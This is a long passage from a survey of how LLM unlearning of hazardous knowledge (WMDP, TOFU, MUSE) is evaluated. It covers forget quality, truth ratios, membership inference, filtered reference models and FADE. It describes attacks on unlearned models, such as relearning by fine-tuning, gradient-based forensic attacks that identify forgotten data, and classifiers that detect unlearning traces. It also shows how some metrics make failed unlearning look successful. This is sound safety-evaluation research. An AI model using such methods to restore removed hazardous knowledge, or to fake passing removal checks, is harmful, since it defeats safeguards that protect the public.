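The test uses D and the number of questions to compute a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value forget quality. A high value means the test detects no difference between the two models. The usual threshold for detecting one is a p-value below 0.05. In one of their illustrations, two models trained on the same data and tested on it had a p-value of 0.90. When they compared a model trained on all 200 authors with one trained without the forgotten 10%, the p-value on the questions about that 10% was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

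They considered and rejected simpler designs. A t-test compares averages, so it could miss differences in how the values are spread. Raw probabilities can differ between two models that both never saw the forget set, for example because their training used different random seeds. ROUGE was unsuitable because two answers with the same low score may have nothing else in common. These objections are reasonable when testing whether two models behave alike, but they matter less when testing whether one model can answer a dangerous question.

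A p-value also depends on the number of questions, which makes forget quality hard to compare across forget sets. If the largest gap is 0.3, the p-value is about 0.05 with the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set and less than one in a trillion with the 400 in its largest. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so even if a reference model were available, a small and harmless difference from it could produce a very low forget quality.

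Forget quality can differ greatly from what a safety evaluator wants to measure. In Tang and Khanna's tests on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, RMU had lower scores for text overlap and extraction strength on the forgotten authors than the other five standard methods, but it also had the worst forget quality of the six, at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The model had stopped producing the answers, but it did not treat them as a model never trained on them would. That difference might matter for a privacy claim because it could reveal that something had been deleted, but it would not in itself matter for hazardous knowledge.

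Block and colleagues found the opposite combination when they used RMU to make a model forget 5% of the authors. Forget quality averaged 0.53 over five runs, well above the threshold, but the model's utility score was zero. Its ROUGE score on the authors it was meant to remember fell to 0.04, far below what even a model without the knowledge would get by repeating the question. Maini and colleagues always plot forget quality against utility because an evaluator who saw only forget quality could mistake a ruined model for a successful one.

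### A better score with nothing forgotten

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence against forget quality in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, then used gradient ascent to make it forget 1% of the data (two authors and 40 questions). They report forget quality as a logarithm, so 0 is perfect and lower scores are worse. The model's score rose from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 afterwards, which looks like substantial progress.

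The model still had the answers. When asked about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the authors it should have forgotten, it replied in the exact words of the training data that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When Cho and colleagues recalculated forget quality with the original answers in place of the paraphrases, the score fell to −31.05. It also dropped on the 10% forget set, so the effect was not limited to a small sample.

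The difference comes from the paraphrases. The unlearned model gave the paraphrased answers probabilities similar to the reference model's, but it still gave the original answers very high probabilities. Maini and colleagues had introduced paraphrases to keep memorized wording from exaggerating what a model knows, but here the paraphrases concealed that the model still had both the memorized wording and the fact. Any of the text-overlap scores would have detected the problem, since a word-for-word answer has a ROUGE-L score of 1.

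The model still failed TOFU's test. Cho and colleagues describe their scores as base-10 logarithms, which would make −5.03 a p-value of about 0.00001, far below 0.05. The base is in some doubt, because they report a score of −31.05, and a test with one truth ratio for each of 40 questions cannot give a base-10 value below about −22.7. But if the logarithms are natural, −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.007, and the model still fails. The experiment therefore shows that an improvement in forget quality can be meaningless. Such an improvement could easily mislead a researcher who ranks methods by their scores, as most papers do.

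The same paper also shows that a nearly perfect score can be misleading. On the 10% forget set, a method called inverted hinge loss came close to the best possible forget quality and kept its utility score high. But when Cho and colleagues sampled the model's answers to a question about what one forgotten author's father did for a living, a typical response was just the word "the" repeated. Reference models gave ordinary guesses, such as dermatologist or photographer. The truth ratio could not capture this difference because it depends only on the probabilities of answers the evaluator wrote beforehand.

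Cho and colleagues propose replacing forget quality with a comparison of the answers that the unlearned and reference models generate themselves. This removes the dependence on prepared answers but still requires a reference model, which WMDP does not have. They also criticize benchmarks that rely on chosen reference outputs more generally, and they include WMDP among these. Its four-option questions are small sets of prepared answers, and a model might choose the wrong option but still explain the right answer when asked in another way.

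### The truth ratio and multiple choice

Multiple-choice accuracy and the truth ratio both compare a right answer with several wrong ones, and both can use probabilities instead of asking the model to write. The usual WMDP score, as in *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), depends on which option has the highest probability. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a formula even closer to the truth ratio. It adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each candidate answer and selects the candidate with the highest total. This formula differs from the truth ratio mainly in that it does not adjust for length and records only which candidate came first.

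The two formulas are similar, but there is no evidence that one was the source of the other. Maini and colleagues did not present the truth ratio as a kind of exam, nor did Li and colleagues present WMDP as a simplified truth ratio. Multiple-choice tests of language models are older than both benchmarks.

Keeping only the first place loses information, as the following invented cases show. All the values are length-normalised probabilities for one four-option question.

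| Right answer | Wrong answers | Truth ratio | Right answer's share of the total | Multiple-choice result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 57% | Correct |
| 0.12 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.83 | 29% | Correct |
| 0.10 | 0.11, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.70 | 32% | Wrong |

Between the first row and the second, the model loses nearly all its preference for the right answer, but multiple-choice accuracy does not change. In the third row, that preference is slightly stronger than in the second, but one wrong answer now ranks just above the right one, so the question counts as forgotten. A small change in the model could reverse the result. Over hundreds of questions, some of these errors cancel out, and accuracy falls as knowledge disappears. But an unlearning method that pushed one wrong answer just above the right one on every question would reduce accuracy to zero and leave most of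 the model's preferences intact.

The truth ratio has the opposite weakness. It averages over the wrong answers, so a single highly probable one has too little effect on the score if the evaluator wants to predict the model's answer. In the third row, the model would choose a wrong answer even though the ratio favours the correct one.

The fourth column also comes from TOFU. For questions about real authors and general facts, Maini and colleagues divide the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the options. They use this share to check what a model has kept, but evaluators can also use it to check what a model has lost. On a four-option question, a model with no preference has a share of 25%, which matches chance-level accuracy. Safety evaluators could report the share alongside accuracy without writing new questions or training a reference model.

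Fan and colleagues show that recording only the highest-scoring option can also hide how unlearning changed a model. They examined the scores that two unlearned models gave to the letters A, B, C and D, along with each model's four most likely next tokens. NPO had pushed all four letters down to similarly low scores, far below the meaningless tokens that had become most likely. RMU had left the scores closer to the original model's but changed the ranking of the letters. A ratio between the letters would not fully capture this difference, because the important change under NPO was that all four had become unlikely. An evaluator needs the probabilities themselves, or the text the model writes, to see it.

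### What graded and free-text scores can add

Maini and colleagues give two reasons for combining probabilities with ROUGE, and both apply to hazardous knowledge. First, a model's most likely answer can become wrong while the probability of the right answer barely changes, which they call an "illusion of forgetting". Second, the right answer can become less probable but remain the model's first choice, so the user still reads the same answer. A text score alone would miss the first case, and multiple-choice accuracy could miss either.

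Some people who seek dangerous information may already have part of it, and a model that can complete a half-finished procedure helps them. Extraction strength indicates how much they would already need to have, because it measures how much of a text an evaluator must supply before the model reproduces the rest. It would miss a correct completion in different words, so it could show that the model can help such a person but could not rule it out.

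The entailment score that Fan and colleagues used on WMDP provides the strongest case for testing free text. A second model judges replies by their meaning, so "Traffic first crossed it in 1932" should pass and "The bridge opened in 1954" should fail. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct model's replies implied the right answer on 70% of the questions. This fell to 2% after NPO and 16% after RMU, although the two unlearned models had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy, at 28% and 27%.

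| Model | Replies that imply the right answer |
|---|---|
| Original | 70% |
| SimNPO | 0% |
| NPO | 2% |
| RMU | 16% |
| DPO, which trains the model to prefer refusals | 24% |
| ELM, which imitates the answers of a novice | 38% |

Fan and colleagues repeated the measurement with two other judges, and the general pattern held. RMU's figure was 17% with a larger judge and 12% with GPT-4o-mini. The judges could still share some errors, and nobody measured how often a model with no knowledge of the subject would answer correctly by luck, so it is unclear how much of RMU's 16% is remaining knowledge. NPO's 2% does not show that it removed more, since its replies were often gibberish. The results do show that two models with nearly equal exam scores can differ considerably in how often they write a correct answer.

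Wang and colleagues, in turn, left multiple-choice accuracy out of their candidate metrics for unlearning because it depends on questions that someone has to write for each task. They wanted a score that would work on any text without special prompts. Safety researchers' reasons for using multiple choice are just as practical, and neither their reasons nor Wang and colleagues' help much in judging which score better measures what a model knows.

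Tang and Khanna, like earlier researchers, use different metrics for different benchmarks. They report extraction strength, ROUGE and forget quality on TOFU, but measure forgetting on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by accuracy, using 25% in place of the score of a reference model they could not train. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) also relies on accuracy for WMDP. It excludes several unlearning methods from its WMDP tests because they need question-answer pairs for training, and WMDP's forget set is plain text.

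The same shortage makes a knowledge-memorization score harder to calculate on WMDP, but it is not a serious barrier. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from novels and news articles, and Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o convert WMDP's biology texts into questions and answers to train refusal-based methods. An evaluator could hold out some of those questions for testing and score the replies by meaning. The questions would need the same expert screening as WMDP's own, because a published set of open questions with full answers could teach the material.

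## Does it matter for safety whether training data can be detected?

For safety, it usually matters little whether an outsider can tell that a given scientific paper was in a model's training data, because the paper is public and the model could have learned its contents elsewhere. Membership inference also works poorly on very large pretraining datasets, so a model that still has all its hazardous knowledge could pass the test. One argument for using the test anyway is that traces of unlearning might reveal what a developer removed. Researchers have found such traces, even in models unlearned on WMDP, but detecting a trace falls far short of recovering a dangerous fact. Another argument is that a remaining membership signal might warn of remaining knowledge. This warning is unreliable, because MUSE's results include a model that looks over-unlearned by this test and still answers many of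 the questions it should fail.

### From token probabilities to a leakage score

A language model tends to give higher probabilities to text it trained on than to similar text it has never seen. The simplest membership test therefore measures a text's loss, the average negative log probability of its tokens. A low loss suggests that the text was in the training data, but the text may just be easy to predict.

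MUSE uses a test called Min-K% Prob. As Fang and colleagues describe it, an evaluator calculates the log probability of every token in a text and averages only the lowest K%. Suppose a five-token text has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.01, and K is 40. The test uses only the last two tokens, whose negative log probabilities average 3.8. If training on the text raised their probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, the average would fall to 1.1.

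The evaluator scores every text in the forget set and in a holdout set of comparable texts that the model never saw. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises how well the scores separate the two sets. The ROC curve plots the share of forget-set texts that score above each threshold against the share of holdout texts that do. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set text scores higher than a randomly chosen holdout text. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores do not separate the sets, while 0 and 1 both mean perfect separation.

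Lee and colleagues define privacy leakage as the relative gap between the AUCs of the unlearned model and the retrained reference model:

privacy leakage = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) ÷ AUC_retrained

If the unlearned model has an AUC of 0.75 and the reference model has 0.50, the leakage is 0.25 ÷ 0.50, or +50%. Lee and colleagues class large positive values as over-unlearning. In MUSE's results on news, the original model, which trained on the forget set, has an AUC close to 0 and a leakage of −99.8%. The sign is easy to misread because papers on membership inference usually calculate AUC the other way, so that 1 means the attack identifies every training text. Under that convention, 0.75 would mean that the model has forgotten too little.

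| AUC of unlearned model | AUC of reference model | Privacy leakage | Meaning in MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | −50% | Under-unlearning: forget-set texts look more familiar than unseen ones |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | No detectable difference from the reference model |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | +50% | Over-unlearning: forget-set texts look stranger than unseen ones |

The formula uses the reference model's AUC instead of assuming 0.5, because the forget and holdout sets may differ from the start. On the news data, the reference model's AUC was 0.47. Lee and colleagues accept any leakage between −5% and +5%.

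### A patient's record and a biology paper

Lee and colleagues illustrate why leakage matters with a patient whose record helped train a diagnostic model. Anyone who can tell that the record was in the training data can link the patient to the disease. Under-unlearning can reveal this because the model still gives the record a higher probability than comparable records it never saw, and over-unlearning is just as revealing because it pushes the probability below theirs. The patient is safest if the record's probability matches that of comparable unseen records, even if that requires a less drastic change to the model.

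WMDP has no patient whose privacy needs protecting, and Li and colleagues have already published a description of its forget sets, which consist of scientific papers and GitHub passages. Learning that a particular paper was in the training data would give someone no dangerous knowledge, and they could read the paper anyway. The model also doesn't become more helpful to an attacker if it assigns the paper's text an unusually low probability.

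Over-unlearning could still do damage if it spread to harmless subjects. In MUSE's news tests, NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set made the forget set much less probable, but it also affected the retain and holdout sets. Safety evaluators can measure such damage directly, without a membership test, by asking the model questions about harmless subjects.

Barez and colleagues treat membership inference as an optional metric, mainly for privacy. Their summary of evaluation criteria lists resistance to membership inference attacks without tying it to privacy, but for safety they recommend adversarial evaluation, including analysis of a model's internal mechanisms and prompts that draw out knowledge. Their recommendation supports adding adversarial tests, but it does not show that membership is irrelevant to safety. Deeb and Roger object more directly that membership inference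 concerns texts rather than facts.

### Practical obstacles

An evaluator who computed a membership score on WMDP would have a weak signal from the start. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks, including Min-K% Prob, on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They compared training texts with unseen texts from the same sources, which developers had set aside for testing. In their results, an AUC above 0.5 means that an attack detects training texts. No attack reached 0.6 on any source except GitHub.

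The closest match to WMDP's biology papers is PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. AUCs for the largest Pythia model were between 0.50 and 0.56 on PubMed Central papers, and between 0.56 and 0.69 on GitHub code, which is closer to WMDP's cybersecurity texts. An evaluator could therefore find an AUC near 0.5 on biology before unlearning, so the same AUC afterwards would not show that unlearning had changed anything. MUSE avoids this problem by fine-tuning the model on the forget set before unlearning, which is why the news articles are so easy to detect in its original model.

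Duan and colleagues say the signal is weak partly because developers train large models on huge collections of text that the models see about once. In separate models trained repeatedly on the same data, the attacks worked better with each pass. Unseen texts also overlap heavily with training texts. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen PubMed Central papers also occurred in the training data, and for GitHub the figure was 77%.

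Their attacks used fairly little compute, so a stronger one might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They used LiRA, which trains many comparison models on random halves of a dataset and checks how a text's loss differs between models that did and did not see it. They trained over 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters each. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when models saw a typical amount of data once. The AUC reached 0.80 on one model after ten passes through the data. Stronger attacks therefore help, but detection also depends heavily on how often a model sees a text.

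*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a different objection from researchers, who consider membership inference unsuitable for large language models because it typically requires training many auxiliary models. That is true of LiRA, but Min-K% Prob needs only the probabilities of the model under test, so this objection cannot explain why WMDP evaluators left it out. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, March 2026) still described reported attacks on large language models as only marginally better than guessing, and turned to the models' internal states for a stronger signal.

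*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference does work on large language models when an evaluator tests many documents together. This approach would suit WMDP's biology forget set, which contains many papers. But it would only show that the collection was in the training data, which is not what a safety evaluator needs to know.

The unseen texts used for comparison can also skew a membership test. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned two small models on texts from two membership benchmarks, then repeated the fine-tuning without the forget set. Since the repeated runs never used those texts, a sound test should have given an AUC near 0.5. It gave about 0.47 for both models on arXiv abstracts, but on books it gave 0.26 for one and 0.12 for the other. The benchmark's "unseen" books came from a different population,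 so the test was partly detecting a difference between kinds of book. When Gulati and Wunder compared the forgotten books with unused books from the same pool, the AUC of 0.26 rose to 0.52. They made this change after seeing the problem and tried it on only one model, but the result is a strong reason to check whether 0.5 is the right target before using it.

An AUC near 0.5 can also come from a broken model. Gulati and Wunder tried gradient ascent on the abstracts at seven strengths, alternating it with ordinary training on the retain set. Four strengths gave average AUCs in the acceptable range, but all four severely damaged the model. Perplexity on the retained texts, which measures how badly a model predicts them, rose at least twelvefold.

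*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* describes another way to obtain comparable unseen examples. Its November 2026 version replaces the names and attributes in questions about forgotten authors with those of authors who appear nowhere in the data. This works for invented people, but a similar swap in biology would often produce false claims, to which a model might assign a low probability simply because they are false.

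The remaining requirement is a retrained reference model, which WMDP lacks. Even on TOFU, where training such a model takes little compute, Dorna and colleagues did not use privacy scores to choose each unlearning method's settings. They considered this impractical because a developer would need both a matched set of unseen texts and a model trained without the forget set.

### Could traces reveal what a developer removed?

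An attacker might also try to find out what a developer made a model forget, rather than what it originally learned. The main evidence comes from *FUMA* (Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks), a Stanford study of 258 unlearned models by Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), titled *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. They unlearned question-and-answer pairs from Llama-2-7B, usually one pair per model. Some pairs came from TOFU, and others were facts about real public figures that the model had learned in its original training. The attacker gets the unlearned model and a list of candidate questions, and has to pick out the one the model unlearned.

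With five candidates, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The best attack succeeded 99% of the time, and 98% with 1,000 candidates. It measures the gradient, which indicates how strongly a question would change each weight if training continued. Deepak and colleagues had unlearned the facts by training small sets of added weights, and the attack compares gradients in the added weights with those in the original ones. An attacker therefore needs to have the weights and know which ones the developer added. A simpler gradient attack without this comparison succeeded 41% of the time on the easier lists.

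Attacks without access to the weights performed close to chance. Whether they used loss or had GPT-4 read the models' answers, they succeeded at most 23% of the time. This greatly limits the risk in Li and colleagues' main scenario, in which a company keeps the weights private. If an attacker has the weights, relearning is a more direct threat because it may restore the knowledge, not just identify it. Deepak and colleagues did not test WMDP but suggest it for future work.

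In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on models' written answers or internal activations to distinguish original models from those that had unlearned WMDP material with RMU or NPO. The classifiers could exceed 90% accuracy even on questions unrelated to the forgotten material, and larger models were easier to detect. Chen and colleagues also found that output statistics can indicate whether a given text belongs to the forget set.

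This is the best evidence that safety-driven unlearning leaves visible traces, and Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could use them to reverse-engineer the forgotten information. But recognising an unlearned model does not give an attacker the information it lost. Any user can tell what subject was removed if a model refuses biology questions or answers them with nonsense, and the subjects that WMDP covers are already public. Traces would matter more if a developer had removed knowledge of a danger that was not widely known, because an attacker with a list of ideas could learn which one the developer took seriously.

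Some attacks compare versions of a model from before and after unlearning. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) uses this comparison to infer whether a removed text had been in the training data, and *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents an attack that extracts data even after exact retraining. Gulati and Wunder identified deleted texts with AUCs above 0.99 by comparing the original model with an exactly retrained one. This should worry a privacy regulator, because exact retraining is supposed to be the ideal outcome. For hazardous knowledge, an attacker with free use of the original model could ask it the dangerous question directly. The comparison would help mainly if the original model refused such questions but still exposed its token probabilities.

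### Does a membership signal warn of remaining knowledge?

Whether training data can be detected matters for safety in some settings. Dorna and colleagues used four membership tests to distinguish models that had learned a set of TOFU facts from models that had not, and obtained AUCs between 0.81 and 0.93, although compressing a model's weights can be enough to change such scores. TOFU suits these tests unusually well because its authors are invented, so training on the texts and knowing the facts nearly always go together, which is often not the case for hazardous science.

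Lee and colleagues reported that, even on MUSE, how detectable the training data is does not always match how much of its knowledge the model retains. The knowledge scores in this table are MUSE's knowledge-memorization scores on the forget set, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Material and model | Knowledge score | Reference model's knowledge score | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, original model | 63.9 | 33.1 | −99.8% |
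| News, NPO with retain-set training | 54.6 | 33.1 | +105.8% |
| Books, gradient difference | 0.0 | 28.9 | −26.5% |

A safety evaluator relying on the leakage score would have been misled on both news and books. On news, the NPO model gave the articles it was meant to forget far lower probabilities than a model that never saw them would. The evaluator would conclude that it had forgotten too much, but the model kept most of its ability to answer questions about those articles. On books, the score indicated that the gradient difference model had forgotten too little, although it could not answer the questions at all.

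Rewording also makes training data harder to detect. When Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in training texts, membership inference attacks classified the altered texts as unseen, often more confidently than texts the model had never been trained on. A model could therefore retain detailed knowledge of a procedure and still show no membership signal for a lightly edited description of it.

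A strong signal does not mean the model can reproduce the text either. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be training data, of which 713 were. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. For the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success. This experiment tested word-for-word copying, so it does not show whether the model had learned facts from those texts.

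*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) supports the broader worry that unlearning leaves information behind. It estimates how much information about the forgotten data the original and unlearned models still share, and finds that this information can persist even when unlearning appears successful by standard metrics. The amount that remains correlates strongly with vulnerability to attack. But this measure differs from membership inference, which the paper criticises for failing to show how much information a method removed.

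Membership inference is easier to justify in safety testing when a hazard comes from a single document, such as an unpublished genetic sequence, because the model could have learned the sequence only from that document, and the document's presence in the training data might itself be secret. Extraction strength would still be a more direct test.

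## When is a retrained model the right standard of comparison?

A retrained model is the right standard when a claim concerns particular data, because it shows how the model would have behaved without them. It is a poor target for safety-driven unlearning, because a model that never saw any hazardous documents may still infer some of their contents. Since 2025, safety researchers have also used models retrained on filtered data to measure how much further training an attacker needs to restore the missing knowledge. This is more useful to a safety evaluator than checking whether two models give similar outputs. In one experiment, a model whose outputs almost exactly matched a filtered model's still relearned the missing knowledge much faster.

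### What the standard requires

Cho and colleagues write the standard as a condition on every possible input x:

f_unlearned(x) ≈ f_retrained(x)

The condition covers every input, so a method fails if it makes a model forget an author but ruins its arithmetic. A method also fails if it makes a model refuse a question that the retrained model would have answered with a guess.

Training is partly random, so there is no single retrained model to match. Cho and colleagues trained three reference models on the same TOFU data with different random seeds, then asked each about the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, a fictitious author absent from their training data. One model gave "a professional videographer" a probability of about 0.30, another about 0.06 and the third about 0.002. An evaluator with only one reference model could mistake such variation for a failure to unlearn.

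Each reference model for TOFU needs only a short fine-tuning run, so an evaluator can train several. TOFU's facts are about invented authors, but this did not at first rule out other sources for the forgotten facts. When Maini and colleagues first had GPT-4 invent 50 authors, it gave most of them birth dates between 1970 and 1980, often in August, and kept using words such as "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. A model trained on some of these authors could have guessed details about the others, so Maini and colleagues set such details in advance for the final dataset.

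Tests on WMDP start from a model that is already trained. To get a reference model, evaluators would have to obtain the original training data, find every document that teaches the hazardous knowledge, and train a new model from scratch without them.

### Cost and the choice of documents

The cost of retraining limits which models researchers can study in this way, but it does not make the comparison misleading. Researchers have already retrained fairly small models. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They trained only until the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions and used the rest of their compute for filtered versions, so the models are weaker than others of their size.

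Deciding which documents to leave out is a more basic problem, because filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A reference model trained on data filtered with this classifier would miss a lot of harmless biology and still see some hazardous material.

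A filter that removes whole documents can also miss knowledge scattered through other texts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. For their own experiments, they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, some without medical documents and others without medical tokens, wherever these occurred.

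Rathi and Radford then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered models did. For the largest models, it would need about one thirtieth of the original amount to match document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth to match token filtering. Either filtered model could count as one trained without medicine, yet they differ greatly in how well they predict medical text. An evaluator comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one has to choose between them, and the result may depend on that choice.

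Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Spiderman. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of the character they find but keep photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would be more thorough, but would remove far more than the developer intended.

### What a retrained model can still work out

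Even if retraining cost nothing and a developer could list every relevant document, Bogen and colleagues would object that a retrained model can infer information that was not in its training data. It might produce a deleted phone number, for example, because it has learned from many other phone numbers.

They also describe a company that deletes everything about one person and retrains its model. The model has still learned from data about similar people, so when a user supplies the person's address and other public details, it may correctly infer the person's health condition. Retraining may satisfy someone who objected only to the use of their data without consent, but not someone who wanted to keep their condition private.

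Matching a retrained model is the wrong goal for hazardous-knowledge removal, because dangerous answers are a risk however the model arrives at them. Suppose a model retrained without the hazardous data still gets 60% of a set of dangerous questions right by combining facts from ordinary chemistry. An unlearned model that also gets 60% right matches it, and one that gets 25% right does not, although the second model is safer. This would be true even if retraining took little compute.

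Comparison with a retrained model can mislead even in copyright disputes, where it looks most natural. A company accused of copying might retrain its model without the plaintiff's work, show that the new model still produces similar pictures, and claim independent creation. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies of the work, or works derived from it, may remain in the training data. Different pictures would not prove copying either, because two training runs on identical data can produce noticeably different outputs.

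Experiments so far suggest that filtered models infer little of the knowledge that was removed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions for which each possible answer was scored separately. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise scientific facts because models learn them from a small share of documents. They do not expect it to work as well for tendencies such as toxic language, which require no precise knowledge. However, all these models are small by current standards, and a more capable one might infer more from the remaining data.

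A user can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, but much worse after circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

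A model that had never studied the subject could still read the abstract and answer, so the circuit-broken model's failure to do so is a fault by the retrained-model standard. A safety evaluator might reasonably count that failure as a benefit, though perhaps a modest one, since O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to search for such texts can read them without the model's help. None of their defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

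### How fast filtered models relearn

Despite these objections, filtered models have become important in safety research for measuring how hard it is to restore missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Their stronger filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens.

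In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues released models trained on filtered data and suggested using them to test unlearning methods. These models give WMDP an approximate retrained reference model, although Fang and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no retrained model was available for it. They are only approximate because the filter also removed harmless documents, and the models saw some of the remaining text more than once to make up for what was removed.

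O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models with 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of biology text, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as models protected after pretraining by existing methods. The researchers acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms, but think good training data on real hazards may be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power.

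Shilov and colleagues compared filtering with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the model for one subject, lets labelled texts on that subject change only that part, and sets it to zero after training. They trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. One filter removed only articles classified as biology, while a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

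One study measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens, while the strictly filtered model and the model with gradient masking each needed 92 million. The larger amount is roughly two-thirds of the about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology articles in the original training data.

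Shilov and colleagues treat a perfectly filtered model as the best possible result. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, they trained a series of ordinary models on increasing amounts of Spanish, so they could express a model's knowledge of Spanish as an amount of training text. One model trained with gradient masking on data that included 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Comparison with the series shows how much Spanish a model has learned, whereas comparison with a single retrained model shows only whether the two match.

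In Rathi and Radford's relearning tests, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as the 1.8-billion-parameter RMU model to regain the unfiltered model's performance on medical text. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. An evaluator could therefore conclude that RMU was far worse than filtering or only slightly worse, depending on which filtered model served as the reference.

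### Models that resist better than filtered ones

For safety, a model should ideally resist relearning even more than a filtered model does. O'Brien and colleagues tried to achieve this by adding documents with false information about biological threats to the training data. This may have slowed relearning a little, but they found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions.

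In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) succeeded with a simpler method. They removed the most medical fifth of a training corpus and trained on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

The table gives this count alongside the one from Shilov and colleagues. The figures are comparable only within a row, because the two teams used different data, model sizes and attack settings.

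| Study and removed subject | RMU | Document filtering | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | 13 million | 85 million (biology only), 92 million (strict) | 92 million (gradient masking) |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1.03 billion parameters | 0.15 million (on top of filtering) | 0.10 million | 0.23 million (token filtering), 2.09 million (DETER) |

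Regaining the knowledge took about 20 times as much medical text with DETER as with document filtering. This advantage grew with model size, from about three times in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters. But every model eventually regained the knowledge, and the 2.09 million tokens required were only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as a substitute for hazardous subjects, so their results do not show that DETER would work equally well on biological weapons.

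A privacy evaluator, who wants the model to match a retrained one, would say that DETER over-unlearns. In the largest models, document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27 compared with the unfiltered model, while DETER raised it by 4.09. The DETER model was therefore much worse at medicine than a model trained without most medical documents. For safety, the extra loss matters only if it extends to subjects the model should know. DETER caused some damage to biology, the closest subject, but little to general knowledge.

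### Comparing whole output distributions

Cho and colleagues want evaluators to apply the retrained-model standard more strictly. The measure they propose in place of forget quality is FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). For a prompt c, it adds two averages:

FADE = average over x from the retrained model of log [ p_retrained(x | c) ÷ p_unlearned(x | c) ] + average over x from the unlearned model of log [ p_unlearned(x | c) ÷ p_retrained(x | c) ]

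x is an answer that one of the models generates, and p(x | c) is the probability that a model gives to it. Each average is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first is large if the unlearned model rarely gives the retrained model's usual answers. The second is large if the unlearned model often gives answers that the retrained model would not, such as the forgotten fact.

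Suppose a retrained model answers "dermatologist" half the time and "photographer" half the time, while an unlearned model gives them 90% and 10% of the time. With natural logarithms, the first average is about 0.51 and the second about 0.37, which add up to a FADE of 0.88. Identical distributions would give zero. For real language models, Cho and colleagues estimate the averages from 100 sampled answers per question. They also calculate FADE between retrained models with different random seeds to measure how much distance chance alone produces.

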